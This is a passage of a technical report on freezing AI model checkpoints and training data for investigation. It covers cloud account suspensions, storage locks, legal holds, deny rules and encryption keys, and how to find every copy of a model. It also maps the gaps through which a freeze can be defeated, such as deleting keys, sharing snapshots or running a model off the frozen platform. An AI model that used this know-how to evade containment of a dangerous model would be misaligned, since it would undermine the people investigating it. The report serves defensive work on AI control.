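On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account by mistake. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, ran its dashboard, its API and part of its network on Google's machines. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline, which shows how a suspension takes effect and how a provider reverses it.

According to Railway, the suspension was an automated action that affected many Google Cloud accounts, and Google didn't contact customers beforehand. Railway's report gives the time of the suspension as 22:20 UTC, but it also says that alarms went off at 22:10 and engineers identified the cause at 22:19, so the suspension must have begun taking effect at least ten minutes before the official time. An investigator reconstructing a similar event should compare the provider's stated time with the customer's logs.

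Railway filed an urgent ticket at 22:22, and its account manager at Google got involved. The recovery then went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | What came back | Time since account access returned |
|---|---|---|
| 22:29 | Access to the account | 0 |
| 23:09 | First disk | 40 minutes |
| 23:54 | All disks | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 01:30 | First computing machines | 3 hours 1 minute |
| 01:38 | Networking | 3 hours 9 minutes |
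| 02:55 | Railway's dashboard | 4 hours 26 minutes |
| 07:58 | Railway closes the incident | 9 hours 29 minutes |

Railway regained access to its account at 22:29, but every machine was still stopped and all its disks were inaccessible. The machines, disks and networking each had to be recovered separately. The disks were ready by 23:54, but Railway still couldn't serve its customers because Google's networking wasn't working. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting for Google to confirm whether that delay originated in Google's systems.

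All the disks came back, and the report doesn't mention any lost customer data. So a suspension can block the use of stored data without erasing it, at least for a few hours. This is roughly what a freeze requires, but the customer had no control over when the suspension started or ended, and couldn't have given an investigator access during it.

The block also didn't cover machines outside Google. Railway had other customers' programs on AWS and on its own hardware, and these kept running throughout. People could still reach them at first, because Railway's network kept a temporary list of where each program was. The list began to expire at 22:35, and Railway couldn't refresh it without the system hosted at Google, so eventually nobody could reach any program on the platform. If one of those programs had been a dangerous model, it would have stayed available for at least several minutes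 after the suspension and kept running after that.

The outage also reset Railway's log of which users had accepted its terms of service, so users had to accept them again. This was harmless, but it could have mattered in an investigation into who had agreed to what. Anyone restoring a suspended account should expect side effects like this and copy important records before letting normal services restart.

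### The UniSuper deletion of 2024

In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted a large part of the computer systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. More than half a million members couldn't get into their accounts for about a week.

UniSuper ran these systems in a "private cloud", a group of Google's machines reserved for one customer and running VMware software. According to an account Google Cloud published later that month, its staff had set up the private cloud in 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank, so the tool gave it a fixed term of one year. Nobody noticed, and Google's systems automatically deleted the private cloud when the year ended.

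UniSuper got no warning. Google said it would have notified the customer before a deletion the customer had requested, but nobody had requested this one. The usual safeguards depend on somebody closing an account or sending a delete request, which gives the customer a chance to object. This deletion was scheduled for the end of a term that UniSuper didn't know about.

The two companies' chief executives said in a joint statement that UniSuper kept duplicate systems in two geographies to protect against outages, and that the deletion removed both. Google later gave a slightly different account. It said the deletion affected a single private cloud, in one region but spread across two zones, and that UniSuper's other private clouds and its Google projects were unaffected. In both accounts, one deletion removed all the duplicates because they belonged to the same private cloud subscription.

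UniSuper recovered from its backups. The joint statement credited backups that UniSuper kept with another provider. Google's later account credited third-party backup software and backups in Cloud Storage, in the same region as the deleted systems. It isn't clear whether both accounts describe the same backups. If the only surviving copies were in Google's buckets, UniSuper was fortunate that the mistake affected one private cloud and not the project that held those buckets.

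## Retention locks, legal holds and blocking access

Versions, backups and replicas last only until a person or a rule deletes them. The large providers offer locks that prevent deletion, in some cases even by the account's owner. But a lock doesn't stop anyone from reading the data, so a freeze also needs a way to block reading without destroying anything.

### Write-once storage

Most of these locks follow a model called "write once, read many", or WORM. People can read the saved data as often as they like, but nobody can change or delete it for a set time. Regulated industries long relied on physical media such as optical discs for this, according to AWS's *Applying Amazon S3 Object Lock at scale for petabytes of existing data*. Cloud disks are rewritable, so the storage service protects the data in software, checking for a lock before it carries out a delete command.

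AWS and Microsoft each had the consultancy Cohasset Associates assess their locks against US record-keeping rules for financial firms. Those rules are about preserving records, which helps explain why the locks don't restrict who can read the data.

### S3 Object Lock

Before locking data in an S3 bucket, the owner has to turn on Object Lock, which also turns on versioning. Nobody can turn off either one afterwards. Each object version can still be deleted until it gets a retention period or a legal hold.

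A retention period protects one version until a stated date. Anyone with permission to set retention periods can also extend them. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes, which differ in who can end the protection early:

- In governance mode, people with a special "bypass" permission can shorten the period, remove it or delete the version.
- In compliance mode, nobody can do any of these things, including the account's root user, who normally has full control.

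In governance mode, an administrator who has the bypass permission can delete a locked checkpoint just by clicking "delete" on AWS's website. A request from a program has to include an explicit instruction to bypass the lock, but the website adds that instruction automatically.

In compliance mode, by contrast, nobody can correct a mistake. If someone types 2072 instead of 2027, the company has to store the data for an extra 45 years. AWS also warns that a company can't carry out a legal request to erase personal data while a compliance lock covers it, which could easily happen with a training dataset. A bucket policy (a set of access rules attached to the bucket) can limit the retention period, which can otherwise be as long as 100 years.

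A legal hold has no end date and lasts until someone removes it. Anyone with permission to manage legal holds can place or remove one. Holds and retention periods work independently, so a version with both stays protected until both have ended. Bypassing governance mode doesn't lift a legal hold. AWS suggests letting the legal team manage holds while IT staff keep their usual storage permissions, so an engineer who can override a retention period still can't delete data under a hold.

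Investigators rarely know how long they will need the data, so a compliance lock might be too short or too long, and one person can end a legal hold in a moment. In September 2026, AWS introduced a compromise called an event hold, which keeps the data protected for a chosen time after somebody releases the hold (AWS, *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026).

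Suppose an administrator places an event hold on a checkpoint in compliance mode, with a duration of 90 days. While the hold is on, the expiry date is always 90 days away. If a dishonest employee releases the hold on 1 June, S3 fixes the expiry date at 30 August, and nobody can move it earlier, even by shortening the duration before releasing the hold. The investigators have 90 days to notice and lock the checkpoint again.

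An event hold in compliance mode therefore seems the best fit for a freeze on S3. In governance mode, anyone with the bypass permission could still delete the checkpoint. The bucket policy should also restrict who can change the hold's duration, because raising it to 100 years would be as irreversible as any other compliance lock.

Companies can get a similar effect with short compliance locks that they keep renewing. AWS has published a design in which a weekly job finds locks that are close to expiring and extends them. If the job extends every lock to 30 days, a checkpoint will still have at least 23 days of protection left when the next renewal is due, even if somebody sabotages that renewal. However, the published design covers only the current version of each object.

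### What happens to a delete command

The result depends on whether the command names a version. Take Monday's checkpoint from the earlier example, version 111111 of model.bin, and suppose it has a legal hold:

1. Someone sends a permanent delete, which names version 111111. S3 refuses and returns a "403 Forbidden" error.
2. Someone sends a simple delete, which names only the file. S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, just as it would without the hold, and version 111111 stays in the bucket.

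A successful deletion doesn't necessarily mean that the lock failed. Lifecycle rules can also add delete markers to locked objects, but they can't remove a locked version.

AWS's *Object Lock considerations* says delete markers are not protected, whatever lock the underlying object has. An employee could remove a marker to hide a deletion, so investigators should save the list of versions and markers somewhere else.

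S3 can't deliver server access logs to a bucket that has Object Lock, so someone has to copy the logs to another bucket that has it in order to lock them.

### Azure policies and Google locks

Azure has retention policies and legal holds too. A retention policy starts unlocked, and people with permission can shorten or delete it. Once someone locks it, nobody can shorten or delete it. Microsoft recommends using the unlocked state only for short tests, typically of less than 24 hours.

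Azure's policies and holds can cover a whole container or individual versions. A legal hold on the container suits a freeze because an administrator can place it on an existing container at any time, without turning on versioning, and it applies to every object inside. The hold must carry a label, such as a case number. Azure logs who set or cleared it and when, but doesn't audit changes to holds on individual versions. Data lake accounts (with a hierarchical namespace) support only container-level policies and holds. Accounts with NFS 3.0 or SFTP turned on don't support them at either level.

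Google Cloud's closest equivalent to a container-wide policy is a bucket retention policy, which covers new uploads and every object already in the bucket, including noncurrent versions. Locking the policy is irreversible. Google also offers a retention lock for single objects, whose unlocked and locked modes work much like S3's governance and compliance modes.

Google's bucket policies and Azure's retention policies both count from when each object was created, so a policy shorter than an object's age doesn't protect it. If a checkpoint is 400 days old and an administrator sets a one-year retention policy, anyone with permission can still delete the checkpoint that day. To protect it for another 180 days, the policy has to last 580 days. In general, the period should be at least the age of the oldest object plus the time the investigators need. New objects in the same bucket then can't be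 deleted until they are 580 days old.

Holds avoid this calculation because they don't depend on age. Google Cloud has two types, which it says differ only in what happens on release. Releasing a "temporary" hold doesn't change the object's retention period, so an old object may become deletable immediately. Releasing an "event-based" hold restarts the bucket's retention period for that object. In a bucket with no retention policy, the two types behave identically, and neither protects the object after release.

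According to Google Cloud's *Use object holds*, managing holds requires permission to view and update buckets and objects, which a project's owner will usually have. The team that trained a model may well have it too, so someone should check who has it before relying on a hold. Google doesn't support holds in buckets with a hierarchical namespace.

### Locks on snapshots and backup vaults

AWS lets customers lock individual disk snapshots for between one day and 100 years. The lock modes have the same names as S3's, but AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts* also describes an optional "cooling-off period" of 1 to 72 hours at the start of a compliance lock. During this period, nobody can delete the snapshot, but people with permission can still shorten or remove the lock.

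The cooling-off period helps catch mistakes, but it is risky if an intruder may still be in the account. If an administrator locks a snapshot at 5 p.m. on a Friday with a 72-hour cooling-off period, the intruder has until 5 p.m. on Monday to unlock and delete it. Without a cooling-off period, the lock is final immediately.

An administrator can lock a snapshot while AWS is still copying its data. The lock's duration starts when the copy is complete. If the copy fails, AWS cancels the lock, so it is worth checking the snapshot later.

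Managed backups have a different lock, which applies to a whole vault. In compliance mode, AWS requires a "grace time" of at least three days, during which people with permission can remove the lock. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove it while the vault contains backups. In governance mode, people with permission can remove the lock at any time.

Locking a vault doesn't extend the life of the backups already in it. If a backup is due to expire on 10 June and an administrator locks the vault on 5 June, the backup still expires on 10 June. AWS rejects changes to the backups in a locked vault, even during the grace time, so the administrator should lengthen the retention of any important backup before locking the vault.

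AWS Backup also has its own legal holds. Nobody can delete a backup under a hold until someone cancels the hold, but AWS shows that cancelling takes one command and a stated reason. The reason could help investigators, but having to give one won't stop a determined employee from deleting the backup.

The main differences between the locks are:

| Lock | What it covers | Longest period | Time to reverse a mistake |
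|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | One version | 100 years | None |
| Azure retention policy | Account, container or version | 400 years | Until someone locks the policy |
| Google bucket retention policy | Whole bucket | 100 years | Until someone locks the policy |
| Google object retention lock | One object | 100 years | Until someone chooses locked mode |
| AWS snapshot lock, compliance mode | One snapshot | 100 years | None, or 1 to 72 hours if chosen |
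| AWS Backup vault lock, compliance mode | Whole vault | Set by each backup's own retention | At least 72 hours |

### What a lock leaves open

A lock on an S3 object covers only the version named in the request. If a team locks Tuesday's version of a checkpoint (121212), Monday's version (111111) can still be deleted. An employee could also upload an altered checkpoint under the same name, model.bin, and an investigator who requested the file by name would get the altered one. Investigators should always request files by version ID.

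In Google Cloud Storage, a lock or hold protects an object's content but not its editable metadata. For example, someone could change the label on a locked checkpoint from "production" to "test", and Google wouldn't keep the old label.

Locks also don't protect data that is already soft-deleted. According to Microsoft, a soft-deleted object in Azure still expires on schedule after an administrator adds a retention policy or legal hold. Someone has to restore the object before either can protect it.

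A more serious gap is that AWS lets people delete the encryption key for locked data. S3 then keeps the locked object, but nobody can read it. AWS's *Considerations for Amazon EBS snapshot lock* confirms that the same can happen to locked snapshots. An employee who can't delete a checkpoint might still destroy it by deleting its key.

Google Cloud won't destroy a key that encrypts an object under a locked retention policy or in locked mode until the retention period has ended and the object has no holds. A hold alone doesn't seem to protect the key.

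Closing the account eventually ends even a compliance lock, as the previous section explained. When someone locks a bucket's retention policy, Google adds a "lien" that prevents the project from being deleted, but the project's owner can remove it. On Azure, a retention policy doesn't exempt a customer from the usual consequences of an unpaid bill, so someone has to keep paying the bill to preserve the evidence.

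### Locking millions of existing objects

On Azure or Google, one setting can protect a whole container or bucket, including everything already in it. S3 has no equivalent. An S3 bucket can have a default retention period, but it applies only to objects uploaded after it is set.

To lock existing objects, an administrator has to run a bulk job through a service called S3 Batch Operations:

1. The administrator makes a list of the objects to lock.
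2. The administrator creates a role that lets the job read the objects and change their locks.
3. The job places a legal hold or retention period on each object in the list.
4. S3 produces a report showing which objects the job locked and which ones failed.

Preparing the list of objects can take longer than running the job. S3 can generate a list immediately, but that list includes only the latest version of each object. If the investigators had used one on Tuesday evening, the job would have locked Tuesday's checkpoint but not Monday's. To include old versions, the administrator normally needs an inventory report, which can take up to 48 hours. For a checkpoint with a few hundred files, listing the versions directly and writing the job's list by hand would be quicker.

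One S3 Batch Operations job can lock up to 20 billion objects, according to AWS. AWS's *Amazon S3 Batch Operations introduces performance improvements* (2025) announced that jobs covering millions of objects now run up to ten times faster. The announcement doesn't give an hourly rate, so an administrator with a large dataset should time a small job first. It also makes sense to set a default retention period on the bucket before starting, because S3's list of objects to lock won't include anything uploaded after S3 creates it.

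Google Cloud's *Storage batch operations* states that several jobs running at once can apply bulk changes, such as holds, to as many as a billion objects within three hours, or about 93,000 per second. That is roughly 33 times faster than the rate Google has given for restoring soft-deleted objects. Placing holds before deletion can therefore take hours on a dataset that would take days to restore.

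The buckets have to be enrolled in Google's "storage intelligence" plan, which is best arranged before an incident. If the list leaves out generation numbers, the job covers only live objects. Google cancels any job that hasn't finished after 14 days. Administrators can do a dry run first to see how many objects a job would affect.

For Azure, Microsoft offers "storage tasks", which can set policies on millions of objects across several storage accounts.

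### Deny rules and withdrawing access

A lock doesn't change read permissions, so people can still run a locked checkpoint or copy it to another bucket where the lock doesn't apply.

On AWS, the most direct remedy is a deny rule, which blocks an action even for people whose other permissions allow it. The rule could block everyone except the investigators from reading objects in the bucket. It has to deny both the permission to read an object and the separate permission to read a particular version of it. Otherwise, people could still download old checkpoints by giving their version IDs.

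The bulk job that places the locks also needs to read the objects, so a rule that blocks everyone could make it fail. The administrator should exempt the job's role until the job finishes.

Deny rules can also protect the locks. For example, one rule could stop everyone outside the legal team from changing legal holds, and another could stop anyone from bypassing governance mode. But anyone who can edit the bucket's policy can delete these rules. Large companies can instead use service control policies, which central administrators apply to whole accounts and the accounts' own administrators can't change.

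Snapshots and backups need a separate rule against sharing. A vault lock stops people from deleting a backup, but AWS says they can still use the ordinary disk commands to share the underlying disk snapshot with another account. An engineer could share it with a personal account and load the model there. AWS recommends denying the command that changes sharing, except for the roles that make the backups. Customers can also block all public sharing of snapshots.

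The owner of a shared snapshot can withdraw the permission. On Google Cloud, a bulk job can remove public access from many objects, but each old version of an object has its own access list, so the job has to identify old versions by their generation numbers. Neither step affects copies that other people have already made.

AWS customers can also disable a machine image, which temporarily blocks them from restoring machines from it but is easy to reverse. The snapshots behind the image still exist, so the administrator also has to control who can create disks from them.

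### Disabling an encryption key

Storage services encrypt the data they hold. By default, the provider manages the keys and the customer cannot disable them. Customers who manage their own keys through the provider's key service can make the data unreadable by disabling the key.

Disabling a key blocks every object, snapshot and backup that depends on it, including copies that nobody has found yet, whereas a deny rule covers only the buckets it names. Disabling the key doesn't affect copies encrypted with a different key or files that somebody has already downloaded. It also blocks any unrelated data that uses the same key, so a company that might need to freeze a model should give that model its own key.

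Google's keys have versions too. When a customer rotates a key, Google creates a new version to encrypt new data, and the old versions still decrypt old data. If a company rotates its key every 90 days and collected a dataset over a year, the files may depend on four or five key versions, so disabling only the newest one would leave most of the dataset readable.

Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says a key version usually remains usable for up to a minute after it is disabled, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Removing permission to use the key takes effect within seconds, so it is safer to do both. In Cloud Storage, a service account decrypts files for whoever requests them, so the administrator has to remove that account's permission, which also blocks the investigators.

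On AWS, the change is almost immediate for new requests, but a disk that is already attached to a running machine keeps working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains why:

1. When the customer creates an encrypted disk, AWS creates a separate "data key" to encrypt its contents. The customer's key encrypts the data key.
2. When someone attaches the disk to a machine, AWS uses the customer's key to decrypt the data key, and keeps the result in the machine's hardware.
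3. The machine uses the data key from then on, so disabling the customer's key has no effect yet.
4. When someone detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware. The next attempt to attach the disk fails.

If a dangerous model is running from such a disk, disabling the key won't stop it. Someone has to stop the model and detach the disk.

Disabling an encryption key doesn't prevent deletion either. Google Cloud notes that people with permission can still list and delete the objects encrypted with it, so the data also needs a lock.

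### Deleting a key destroys the evidence

Disabling or deleting a key immediately stops anyone from using it. An administrator can re-enable a disabled key at any time, but deletion becomes permanent after a waiting period, and the data encrypted with the key then becomes permanently unreadable.

AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, with a default of 30. Deletion can happen up to 24 hours later than scheduled. Google's default is also 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*. An older Google Cloud announcement says customers can choose a period from 1 to 120 days for keys created in Google Cloud, and as little as 0 for keys they import.

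Anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion during the waiting period. If an intruder schedules a key for deletion on 1 June with the shortest wait AWS allows, the company has until 8 June to notice and cancel the deletion. On Google, a key with a one-day wait would be gone on 2 June, unless it protects data under a locked retention period.

AWS and Google Cloud both offer ways to slow key deletion. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a permission rule that can enforce a longer minimum wait. Google lets an organisation set a minimum wait for new keys, and Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* says the organisation can also require keys to be disabled before their destruction is scheduled. AWS logs every scheduled deletion, and customers can set an alarm for attempts to use a key during the wait.

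Recovery is unlikely after a key is destroyed. Google may take up to 45 days from the scheduled destruction to clear the key from its systems, but customers can't get it back in that time. If the customer originally imported the key and kept a copy, Google lets them import it again. AWS doesn't allow this for the symmetric keys that normally protect stored data, because it ties the encrypted data to the deleted key record.

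### Comparing the controls

The table leaves aside account closure, which can defeat any of the locks:

| Control | Does it stop deletion? | Does it stop reading? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 retention, governance mode | Yes, for most people | No | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| S3 retention, compliance mode | Yes | No | Nobody before the end date |
| S3 legal hold | Yes | No | Anyone with permission to manage holds |
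| S3 event hold, compliance mode | Yes, and for a set time after release | No | Anyone with permission can release it, but nobody can skip the set time |
| Azure or Google locked retention policy | Yes, until each object reaches the set age | No | Nobody |
| Azure legal hold | Yes | No | Anyone with permission to clear it |
| Google object hold | Yes | No | Anyone with permission to update the object |
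| AWS snapshot lock, compliance mode | Yes | No | People with permission during any cooling-off period, then nobody |
| AWS Backup vault lock, compliance mode | Yes, until each backup expires | No | People with permission during the grace time, then nobody |
| Deny rule | Only if it covers deletion, and never for lifecycle rules | Yes, if it covers reading | Anyone who can edit the rule |
| Withdrawing sharing | No | Yes, for the people who lose access | Anyone who can share the data again |
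| Disabling a key | No | Yes, except on disks already in use | Anyone who can enable the key |
| Deleting a key | No, and it makes the data permanently unreadable | Yes, except on disks already in use | Anyone who can cancel during the waiting period, then nobody |

A deny rule comes closest to both preventing deletion and blocking use, but it doesn't stop lifecycle rules from deleting data, and one administrator may be able to remove it. It is safer to combine a lock with a deny rule or a disabled key, and to give different people the power to undo them. If the legal team controls the holds and the security team controls the key, an engineer who wants to use or destroy the checkpoint would need help from one of those teams.

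## Finding every copy of a dataset or model checkpoint

The locks and access blocks in the previous section mostly protect copies that somebody has already found. File size is a good place to start when looking for copies of a model checkpoint, because it helps show what a set of files contains and how easily somebody could have taken them.

### How large a checkpoint is

Most models store each weight, or parameter, as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB.

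Training needs several more numbers for each parameter. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the widely used Adam optimizer keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of each weight, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse for very small updates. Adam also keeps two 32-bit values that track recent changes. Together, these three values add 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model.

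Adding the 16-bit weights brings the total to 980 GB, seven times the size of the weights alone. *LLMTailor* (2026) also gives seven times as the minimum for a full checkpoint. A checkpoint without the 16-bit weights takes up 840 GB, and software can recreate those weights by rounding the master copy.

A folder of about 140 GB probably holds a model that people can run but can't easily continue training. A folder of 840 to 980 GB probably also holds the optimizer state, which investigators would need to resume the training run and observe it. Someone who wants to use the model needs only the 140 GB, which takes about 19 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second.

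### One checkpoint, hundreds of files

A model this large doesn't fit on one GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training), so the training software splits it up. It may put different layers on different machines, divide each layer among several GPUs, or do both. It can also divide the optimizer state. To save a checkpoint, each GPU usually writes the part it holds, called a shard.

Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, counted the files that DeepSpeed, a common training program, produces for three models:

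| Model size | Files | 16-bit weights | Optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 140 | 5.8 GB | 35 GB |
| 7 billion | 156 | 13 GB | 82 GB |
| 13 billion | 204 | 25 GB | 148 GB |

The largest model's weights are in 172 files that average about 145 MB. Losing one would remove less than 0.1% of the checkpoint by size, but could leave a layer without its weights, and the model probably wouldn't load. An investigator might be able to rebuild the missing weights from the master copy in the optimizer files. But if one of the 16 optimizer files were missing, the values that track recent changes would be gone for that part of the model.

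A folder can also look complete but lack data the model needs. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training run whose full 923 GB checkpoint omits a 102 GB table of values that never change during training. The software requires the table to be in the machine's memory already, so anyone preserving the checkpoint has to preserve the table separately.

Some systems spread one model state over several saves. With the method in *LayerCheck* (2026), many saves contain only a few of the model's layers, so rebuilding the whole model can require files from earlier saves. An administrator who keeps only the newest folder might preserve only a small fraction of the model.

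The opposite mistake is to dismiss files because the software can't load them. In the system that Han and colleagues built, each GPU's program uploads its shards and then a small file confirming that it has finished. After all the confirmations arrive, a coordinating program adds a final marker. The recovery software ignores any checkpoint without that marker, even if only one shard is missing. Investigators should therefore list the stored files directly and keep the markers along with the shards.

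### From GPU memory to long-term storage

A checkpoint can exist in up to six places while a model is training. Few systems use all of them.

| Place | What removes the copy |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | The next training update, or stopping the program |
| The same machine's main memory | The next save, or switching off the machine |
| A neighbouring machine's memory | A newer save, or switching off the neighbour |
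| The machine's local SSD | Rotation, or replacing the machine |
| Shared file system | Rotation, or a person |
| Object storage | Rotation, a lifecycle rule or a person, though old versions may remain |

A local SSD is a drive inside the machine, unlike the virtual disks covered earlier, which the provider stores separately. On most cloud services, data on a local SSD survives a restart but is lost when the machine is deleted, and often when it is stopped.

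Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) follows this path on a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. At each save, the program copied the model from GPU memory to a reserved area of main memory, and from there to a shared file system. A save took roughly 18 to 32 seconds and wrote about 1.3 TB across the cluster. Each save reused the reserved area, so the copy in main memory lasted only until the next save, usually a little over two hours later.

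Operating systems also keep recently read files in main memory to speed up later reads. Lablup found signs that restarted training sessions were reading data left there by earlier ones. Stopping a program therefore clears its GPU memory but may leave file data in main memory.

The copies on the shared file system lasted much longer. Lablup detected 523 saves in 55 days, and over that time the data on the file system grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mainly because of checkpoints. At 1.3 TB each, 523 checkpoints would take up about 677 TB, but the data grew by only 513 TB, so the team had probably deleted some checkpoints or other files.

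The file system was then 43% full. At the same rate, it would have filled up about 138 days later, and someone would have had to delete old checkpoints or buy more storage. If an investigation begins seven months after an incident, as with Claude Opus 4.6, the checkpoints it needs could easily have been deleted already.

### Copies in a neighbour's memory

TierCheck, the research system built by Han and colleagues, adds copies in other machines' memory so that training can recover quickly from faults. It has three tiers:

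- **Local memory.** These copies survive a software crash, but not the failure of the machine.
- **A neighbouring machine's memory.** These copies survive the failure of one machine, but not a power cut to the whole rack.
- **Remote storage.** These copies survive both.

TierCheck saves the full model periodically, for example every 100 training steps. Between full saves, it records compressed updates that it can replay to reach a later step. Once a newer full save from every machine is safely in remote storage, TierCheck deletes the older copies from memory. It keeps the older updates in remote storage for one more interval, then deletes them.

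Suppose investigators want the model as it was at step 250. TierCheck can rebuild it from the full save at step 200 and the next 50 updates. After the full save at step 300 reaches remote storage, those updates disappear from memory, and after the full save at step 400 does, they disappear from remote storage too. The investigators would then have the model at steps 200 and 300, but not at step 250.

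Switching off the machines immediately would lose anything that hadn't yet reached remote storage, while letting training continue would delete old updates. The best option is probably to pause training, let the uploads finish and turn off automatic deletion. TierCheck is a prototype that Han and colleagues tested on 16 GPUs, so investigators may not encounter this exact design. But before anybody turns off a machine, they should ask whether the training software keeps copies in memory.

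### Shutdowns that create copies

Turning off a machine can also create a new copy. Providers sell spare capacity cheaply on the condition that they can take it back at short notice, so training programs often save a checkpoint when warned. In an AWS test described in *Argus* (2026), the program began saving a checkpoint to S3 one second after the warning arrived. A replacement program resumed training from that checkpoint on another machine about 75 seconds after the first machine had been cleared.

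*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apertus, an open Swiss model, was trained on a supercomputer. The training program saved a final checkpoint shortly before its allotted time ran out, and another job in the queue then continued the training. If an administrator stopped only the current job, the next one might soon resume training. Anyone freezing a model should therefore cancel the queued jobs and automatic restarts first, then look for a checkpoint written during the shutdown.

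Other programs copy checkpoints to another machine on a schedule. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a team that trained a Tamil language model on a rented cloud machine, while a program on the team's own computer fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours. The final checkpoint reached that computer at 07:48. The cloud machine had shut itself down permanently by 07:51, and the checkpoint reached an archive disk at 08:02. A request to the provider at 8 a.m. to freeze the cloud machine would have come too late, even though the team's computer already held a complete copy of the model.

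Until late in the run, the team's program fetched checkpoints but not the training logs, which existed only on the cloud machine. If the machine had failed, investigators would have had the model without much of the record of how it was trained. An inventory should therefore list training logs as well as checkpoints.

In the *FlashNext-RL* run, several machines held copies of the model. The training machine sent new weights to 24 GPUs on three other machines after every step, about every 22 minutes. It saved a full checkpoint to its own local SSD only every 15 steps, or roughly every five and a half hours. Replacing the training machine would have destroyed that checkpoint, but the other three would still have had recent weights in memory and could have kept running the model.

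### How rotation deletes old checkpoints

Training programs often keep only the last few checkpoints, a practice called rotation. *RetainZ* (Chu and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a rule that keeps the latest three. Once the program has safely saved checkpoint 20, it can delete checkpoint 17. Teams often keep occasional "milestone" checkpoints much longer.

If the 504-GPU cluster, which saved about every 2.2 hours, had used that rule, each ordinary checkpoint would have been deleted in less than seven hours. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends a setting that keeps only two checkpoints, which would have shortened this to about four and a half hours. That leaves little time to notice an incident, so turning off rotation is urgent if the training run is still going. Rotation is separate from the storage service's lifecycle rules, so changing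 one doesn't affect the other.

Rotated checkpoints sometimes survive as old versions in a bucket, or in snapshots and backups. Deleted data can also remain on the drive itself. On the type of SSD that Chu and Yang studied, it stays until the drive clears the whole zone containing it, which can't happen while other files in that zone are in use. Recovering it would require access to the physical drive, which a cloud customer usually doesn't have.

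File names can also be misleading. Many programs give the newest checkpoint a fixed name such as "latest", then rename or overwrite it at the next save. *Agaram 2.5B* reports creating a hard link, a second name for the same data on the disk, before copying each checkpoint, so that the data would remain available if the program deleted the first name. Investigators could do the same to keep a checkpoint available while they copy it, but a hard link doesn't protect against a program that overwrites the file's contents.

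### Copies made after training

Before using a training checkpoint, people usually convert it to a format that other programs can read, which creates a second set of files. In the *FlashNext-RL* run, the software saved a 923 GB checkpoint and also exported 16-bit weights for testing and serving the model to users.

They may also quantize the weights, which means storing each one in fewer bits. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a model with about 748 billion parameters stored in 337.6 GiB, roughly a quarter of its 16-bit size, and run on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. At four bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 35 GB and fit on a cheap USB stick, and a search for files near its 16-bit size of about 140 GB would miss it.

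A team may then fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a specific task. This can produce a whole new set of weights or a small "adapter" file that records only the changes. An adapter is useless without the original model, so blocking every copy of the original also blocks the adapter. A fully fine-tuned model works independently and may have inherited whatever behaviour the investigators are worried about. The people ordering a freeze need to decide whether it covers these fine-tuned versions, since a search for copies of the original files won't find them.

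Finished models also spread through the systems that put them into use:

- **Model registries** are catalogues of a company's finished models. Some store the files themselves, while others only record where the files are. Deleting a model's entry may therefore leave the files in place.
- **Container images** are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. If an engineer includes the weights in the package, everyone who downloads the image gets the model.
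- **Inference servers**, which run the model for users, often keep the weights on their local disks so that they can restart quickly. If 50 servers each store a 140 GB model, they hold 7 TB of copies that may not appear in any bucket.

Some copies end up in unintended places. Verma warns that a folder inside a running container can look like shared storage when it is on the machine's own disk. He describes a 152 GB download that seemed to succeed but was invisible to the next container. A search of the shared storage would also miss it. One command shows where each folder is stored, but someone has to run it on each machine before the container is deleted.

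### Copies of datasets

Datasets change form even more often than models. The Apertus team's training text began as compressed files in Parquet, a common table format. The team then converted the text into tokens, the numbers that models read. Coles and colleagues report that the tokenized version took up about 63 TB in roughly 2,800 large files, each with a small index showing where the documents begin. The team later moved the data from hard disks to faster SSD storage. After a move like that, the old copy may still be there and is worth checking for.

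The tokenized files contain the same text as the originals, but their bytes can be completely different, and a keyword search of the storage wouldn't find any of the words. To recognise the files, investigators need the program that converted the text, or at least the records of the job that ran it.

Other versions of a dataset can include filtered or de-duplicated sets, small samples for testing, batches sent to outside companies for labelling, and search indexes built from the text. Machines can also hold copies in memory. On the 504-GPU cluster, each machine loaded about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into main memory when a session started, so the 60 machines used for training held up to 12 TB. Lablup found that they hardly read from the shared file system after that. Blocking access to it wouldn't have stopped a training run that already had its data in memory.

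A model trained on the dataset may be able to reproduce parts of it, but it isn't a copy in the sense used here. Storage records won't show what the model has memorised.

### Building the inventory

An inventory is a list of every known copy, with its location, owner and expiry date. A team can build one by working outwards from the original files:

1. Read the training program's settings and logs to find every location it wrote to. Record the size and checksum of each file.
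2. List the contents of every bucket and file system in all the organisation's accounts and regions, including old versions, soft-deleted objects and unfinished uploads.
3. Check the replication and sharing settings, including past ones, because a bucket that no longer receives new files may still have old ones.
4. Search the backup catalogues for disks that held the files.
5. Use access logs to see who read the files and where they sent them.
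6. Compare the recorded sizes and checksums with those of other stored files.
7. Repeat these steps for each new location until no more turn up.

For example, the access logs might show that a server read all of a checkpoint's files from a bucket. The backup catalogue might then show nightly snapshots of the server's disk, and the sharing settings might show that a partner company has access to one of those snapshots. No single one of these records would reveal the partner's copy.

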